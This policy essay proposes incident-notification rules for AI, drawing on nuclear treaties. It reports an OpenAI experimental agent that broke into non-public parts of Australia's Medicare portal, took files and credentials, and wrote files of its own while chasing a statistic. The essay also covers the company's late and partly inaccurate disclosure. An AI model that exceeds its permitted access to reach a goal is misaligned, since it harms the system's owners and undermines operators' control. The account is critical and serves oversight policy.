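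Astravets shows how much it matters when consultation starts. A developer often needs a large grid connection before it can do much else, so the host state could notify its neighbours when it receives the connection application. It could also forbid site work until the consultation ends, as Finland did while assessing Google's projects. Otherwise, by the time the neighbours reply, the company may have spent too much to realistically change its plan.

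The other steps are easy to copy. The host can translate the assessment, let people abroad comment online and publish the reasons for its decision. Each new phase of an AI campus should count as a major change, because a neighbour that accepted 200 megawatts has not agreed to 5 gigawatts. A joint team like the one at Temelín could check the cooling system, the generators and the effects on a shared grid without seeing the model weights.

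Rights like those at Doel would also be valuable elsewhere. If a host state let residents and neighbours challenge a missing assessment in its courts, foreigners would not have to depend on their governments' bargaining power. But the courts would need the power to act quickly, and judges with little independence might be unwilling to use it.

### Using the procedure for model releases

The written parts of the procedure transfer well to model releases. An assessment could describe what the model can do, how testers examined it, what they don't know and why the developer rejected a more limited release. The home state could publish the assessment and send it to every government. The rule about new information would also be useful. If someone discovered a dangerous ability between approval and release, the home state would have to tell the other governments and, at their request, discuss whether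 to change its decision.

Consultation fails for a general-purpose AI model at the step of identifying the affected states, because the model can put every country at risk. The convention's definitions add to the difficulty, since they cover only harm with a physical origin in another member's territory and exclude effects that are "exclusively of a global nature". The treaty might therefore not cover a model that endangered every country equally.

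The home state could invite written comments within a few weeks instead of holding separate talks. Many governments would ask the same things, so it could publish one answer to each question and explain which comments had changed its decision. An inquiry of up to ten months, as the Espoo procedure allows, would be too slow.

Temelín is a better precedent for the technical work. A small team of experts from the home state, countries without a frontier developer and a neutral body could test each of the most capable models before release. The other governments would receive the team's findings, including any disagreements among its members. To stop the home state from ignoring the findings, the team would need the power to delay a release briefly when it found a serious unanswered question. The United States is unlikely to accept this soon, but a developer might if several large markets made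 it a condition of sale.

The Industrial Accidents Convention is a useful guide for overseeing an AI model after release, since customers will connect the model to tools and systems that no tester saw. Under similar rules, the developer would have to keep showing that the model was safe, and hospitals or power companies that used it would need their own emergency plans.

Consultation over AI models would probably favour countries with something to withhold, as consultation over reactors did. A country with a small market would gain more from guaranteed access to the test team's findings, and help understanding them, than from a formal invitation to talks.

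## Who learns of an incident in time

A state can use most of its oversight rights only after it learns of an incident. In the hospital case, Brazil cannot ask the UAE to cut the power or France to withdraw the agent until somebody traces the attack to Abu Dhabi. The French developer might know first, because it has records of what its agent did, but it might tell only the French government, or nobody.

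### The nuclear rule after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff worked out that the contamination came from elsewhere. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats had asked about it. Earlier warning would have been valuable, partly because iodine tablets protect people best if taken just before or soon after radioactive iodine arrives.

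Governments adopted a treaty on early notification five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must give notice if an accident meets three conditions:

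- It involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or the transport of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another state.

The duty covers a state's own facilities and companies under its jurisdiction or control. It also applies to reactors "wherever located", including floating ones.

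The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect, saying what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send them what it knows about the cause, the contents of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps, and update this information as events develop. If an affected country asks for more, the state must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. Every member names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list and passes on notices.

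The treaty still gives the state that has the accident a lot of discretion. That state judges whether a release could matter abroad, and it must notify others "forthwith" rather than within a fixed number of hours. It may send information in confidence, and when it joins the treaty it can opt out of both arbitration and the World Court. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report. The IAEA notes that reporting is voluntary for accidents that do not meet the treaty's conditions.

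In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Researchers later concluded that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied this. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to endanger health, so a state could have argued that the duty to notify them did not apply.

But at least Europeans knew that something had happened, because radiation sets off detectors in other countries. Under the convention, a member that has no nuclear activities but borders a non-member that does can get IAEA help in planning a monitoring system. An AI agent that enters a foreign computer may leave traces only in log files, which the victim might have no reason to check.

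### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody in Australia noticed. The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the portal, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

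OpenAI discovered the breach only because its models broke into Hugging Face in July. After that incident, the company searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims.

Press reports give conflicting dates, partly because the break-in happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The best evidence is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released to parliament in November at a senator's request. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these documents, and it divides the delay into four parts:

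| Period (Australian dates) | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, once staff had read its email, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Also the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety officials |

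OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports, citing Guardian Australia.

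The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to a public address for reporting weaknesses in the agency's systems, the same one an outside researcher would have used after finding a flaw. But OpenAI's own model had used the flaw to get in, which was much more serious and called for a phone call to someone senior.

The email was also wrong about credentials, such as passwords and keys. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the account OpenAI published on 28 September listed them among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its credentials. Marles had also given an early assurance that the model's contact with three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites had been "entirely normal". But according to the same account, OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key at one of these sites, and the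 company could not tell whether the site's owner had meant the information to be available.

### Australia's own delays

OpenAI's email about a vulnerability reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and its staff found the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The agency then told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear for another four days. Gallagher admitted that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that the agency could manage it better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

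Officials also had to explain why their own systems had missed the intrusion in June. Albanese said the investigation would examine this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal was old, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. If Services Australia had detected the break-in itself, it would not have needed OpenAI's email to close the gap, though it might have struggled to identify who was responsible.

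The government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review how the country handles such incidents. Services Australia was a member, so it was helping to review its own conduct. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the full review secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

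### The law Australia plans

Australian ministers intend to create an AI safety regulator in legislation due in 2027. The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The recommendation is more cautious, saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government has not set a deadline for reports, but it expects to give companies that meet one some protection from penalties (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

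The review also suggested a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Australian law already prohibits breaking into computers, but a prosecutor would probably have to prove that a person intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could have reported it, since the victim was a government agency.

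For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since it is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had opened his evidence with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

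### What each position would have given Australia

Australia was the affected state in June. It was also a state of use, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT there. The United States was the home and supplier state. It was also the host state if the model ran in an American data centre, which seems likely.

Oversight by the host state would have helped Australia least. An American inspector could not have seen from a building's power use that a model running there had entered an Australian server. After 10 September, Australia could have asked the host state to make sure OpenAI preserved its logs, but the company was already offering evidence by then.

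As the home state, the United States could have required OpenAI to report the breach from 12 August. Australia would then have depended on Washington to pass the report on. The American role as chip supplier would not have helped, because licences control who may use the chips and OpenAI was entitled to use them.

Australia could not easily use its rights as an affected state without information. Even on the widest reading of due diligence in cyberspace, the United States would have had to act only after it knew, or should have known, about the intrusion. Australia's government also called the direct effects minor, so it could hardly have claimed significant harm. A treaty modelled on the nuclear one would have required the United States to notify Australia, but the United States can only pass on what companies tell it.

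As a state of use, Australia could have demanded much more by making prompt notice of any break-in a condition of doing business there, including break-ins by models a company had never released. It could then have asked OpenAI directly for a report from 12 August and fined it for being late. Australia had not passed such a law, but it could have done so without anyone's permission.

Under shared oversight, OpenAI could have reported to a joint centre staffed around the clock, which would have forwarded the report to named officials in Canberra. This might have saved most of the nine days that Australia lost after the email and some of OpenAI's 29 days.

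None of the five positions would have led to a warning before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet looked. By then, more than half of the 92 days between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard had passed. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor what models do during testing. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and restricted its research models' internet access.

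### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Three existing laws require frontier developers to report incidents, but none of them requires a report to a foreign government:

| Law | Who receives the report | How soon | Foreign governments included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
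| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | No |
| The EU's AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

The California office may share a report with the state's governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It is unclear whether a foreign police force could count as an appropriate authority in an emergency. The European Union comes closest to a rule for informing affected states. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident to the member state where it occurred. This requirement has not taken effect, and it will not help anyone outside the EU.

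What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. It also covers stolen weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition is largely the same. The Medicare breach injured nobody and cost little, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it in either state.

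Even if the breach had counted, California's deadline would have been 27 August, and New York's would have been 15 August if its law had been in force. Both dates are well before 10 September, but the reports would have gone to those two states. OpenAI did write to the agency whose portal its model had entered, though neither law would have required it to. The EU's AI Act probably would not have applied, because OpenAI never put the model on the EU market.

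High reporting thresholds keep regulators from getting more reports than they can handle, and a state legislature has little reason to consider the Australian government's needs. But a government wants to know about even a small break-in abroad because the next one might reach a power station. Albanese made a similar point when he said that the breach was serious even though its direct effects were minor.

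### Weaknesses in the world's cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a problem that could affect every country. According to their joint statement on OpenAI's website, each company was testing unreleased models when it discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to keep internet traffic secure. Because the problem is mathematical, no single software company can fix it with an update. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics and are unaffected by the findings.

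The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a serious, but not immediate or widespread, threat to systems that protect confidential information. According to 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations with valuable data and critical systems that it was time to switch. The US government may have briefed Britain, a close intelligence partner, beforehand, or the British centre may have reacted quickly.

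Banks in Kenya and hospitals in Brazil presumably use much of the same cryptography. Their governments had no right to be told about the weaknesses at the same time as the US government. They still cannot tell how long they waited, because the companies are not publishing exactly when they found the weaknesses.

Telling one capable government first is defensible. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and if a description of the weaknesses leaked, attackers might work out how to exploit them long before most organisations had switched. The NSA employs many of the world's best cryptographers and can judge how bad the problem is. The public warning also gave other countries the most useful information, which was that they should switch and what to switch to.

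The NSA, however, spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit when other countries' systems stay vulnerable. It has kept flaws secret before. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England in May 2017, spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had secretly exploited until someone stole and published its tool. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. They would have had more time to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw sooner.

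Nothing in the joint statement suggests that the NSA delayed this warning for such a reason, but a government that relies on the same cryptography would reasonably want someone else to have a say in the timing. A small group of national cybersecurity agencies from several regions could receive such reports together, each limiting access to a few named experts. The agencies could keep the method secret and set a deadline for telling every country at least what to replace.

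### Secrecy and false alarms

The dilemma is how to warn people without causing panic or helping attackers, according to an Axios comment cited in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Governments can ease it by notifying the victim and the public separately. In the Medicare case, Services Australia needed the technical details immediately to close the gap, but the public could wait until the gap was closed.

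OpenAI's rules allow for such a delay. On 16 September, six days after its email, the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples, but left out the Medicare breach. Cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", although the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication protects a victim that is still repairing its systems, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

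Secrecy also needs an end date, or a company could use it to avoid embarrassment. Security researchers have long given software makers a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026) reports that Anthropic will cut its usual period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 from January 2027, with exceptions. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, gave one reason to hurry when he said that attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a newly detected vulnerability, down from about two and a half years. OpenAI's email sat unread for more than three times as long as the ten hours he cited.

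False alarms are a serious objection to very early notice. Of the four Australian sites in OpenAI's account, only the Medicare portal was clearly broken into. If companies had to report every odd request that a model sends to a website, officials would soon stop reading the reports, and hoax reports could go unnoticed. A company that must report within a day will also get some facts wrong.

Public health officials deal with a similar problem. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government that learns of an outbreak assesses whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of making the assessment. Even if a government reports nothing, the organisation can follow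 up reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

The test for reporting AI incidents should be simpler, because an engineer may have to apply it at night. A rule could require notice whenever a model enters a system without permission or keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it, even if no one was harmed. This would have covered the Medicare portal incident, but not failed attempts or ordinary browsing.

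### A rule that could work

The nuclear convention puts the duty on states because they usually learn of a reactor accident quickly from the plant's operator. With AI, the company often knows long before any government does, so the duty has to start with the company. A workable rule could have four steps:

1. Within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, the developer tells the organisation affected, the government of the country where it operates, and its own government. A few lines are enough, marked as unconfirmed if necessary.
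2. Within 72 hours, it sends the organisation what it needs to repair the damage, and preserves its logs.
3. It corrects any mistake as soon as it finds one. A correction about credentials, for example, should not wait for a final report.
4. Within 30 days, it publishes a summary, unless the affected government asks for more time because a repair is unfinished.

OpenAI would then have had to warn Australia by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would need to cover models that a company uses only internally and require companies to monitor those models' activity on outside networks. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting incidents by not monitoring for them.

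Each government would have to name a contact point that is staffed at all hours and can check that a message is genuine. Many countries already have a national computer emergency team that could do this, and a small state could use a regional one. Contact points cost little, and Australia could have had one without any new treaty. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, which serves only their two countries but shows that even rivals can see the use of one.

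If the affected organisation is unknown, or the problem could affect everyone, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, the developer would report to a joint centre. The centre would need the power to warn other countries even if the home state objected, because that state may have reasons to stay quiet. The centre could withhold technical details that would help attackers, but it would have to disclose the danger and any advice on reducing it.

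Enforcement could begin with states of use. If Australia, Brazil, Japan and the EU wrote the same reporting duty into their laws, every company that wanted to sell there would have to comply, but would need only one procedure. The United States could still forbid a company to share classified findings, so the rule would work better for break-ins than for discoveries like those in cryptography. Lower penalties for companies that report on time would help with both, because a developer that expects the same fine either way may not report, hoping to avoid detection.

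Such a rule would not cover models whose weights are public. When a criminal runs a copy on rented machines, the model's developer has no logs and may never hear of the attack, so the victim may be the first to notice. Contact points would then have to pass warnings between victims, so that a hospital in Egypt could look for the same signs of intrusion that a hospital in Brazil had found the day before.
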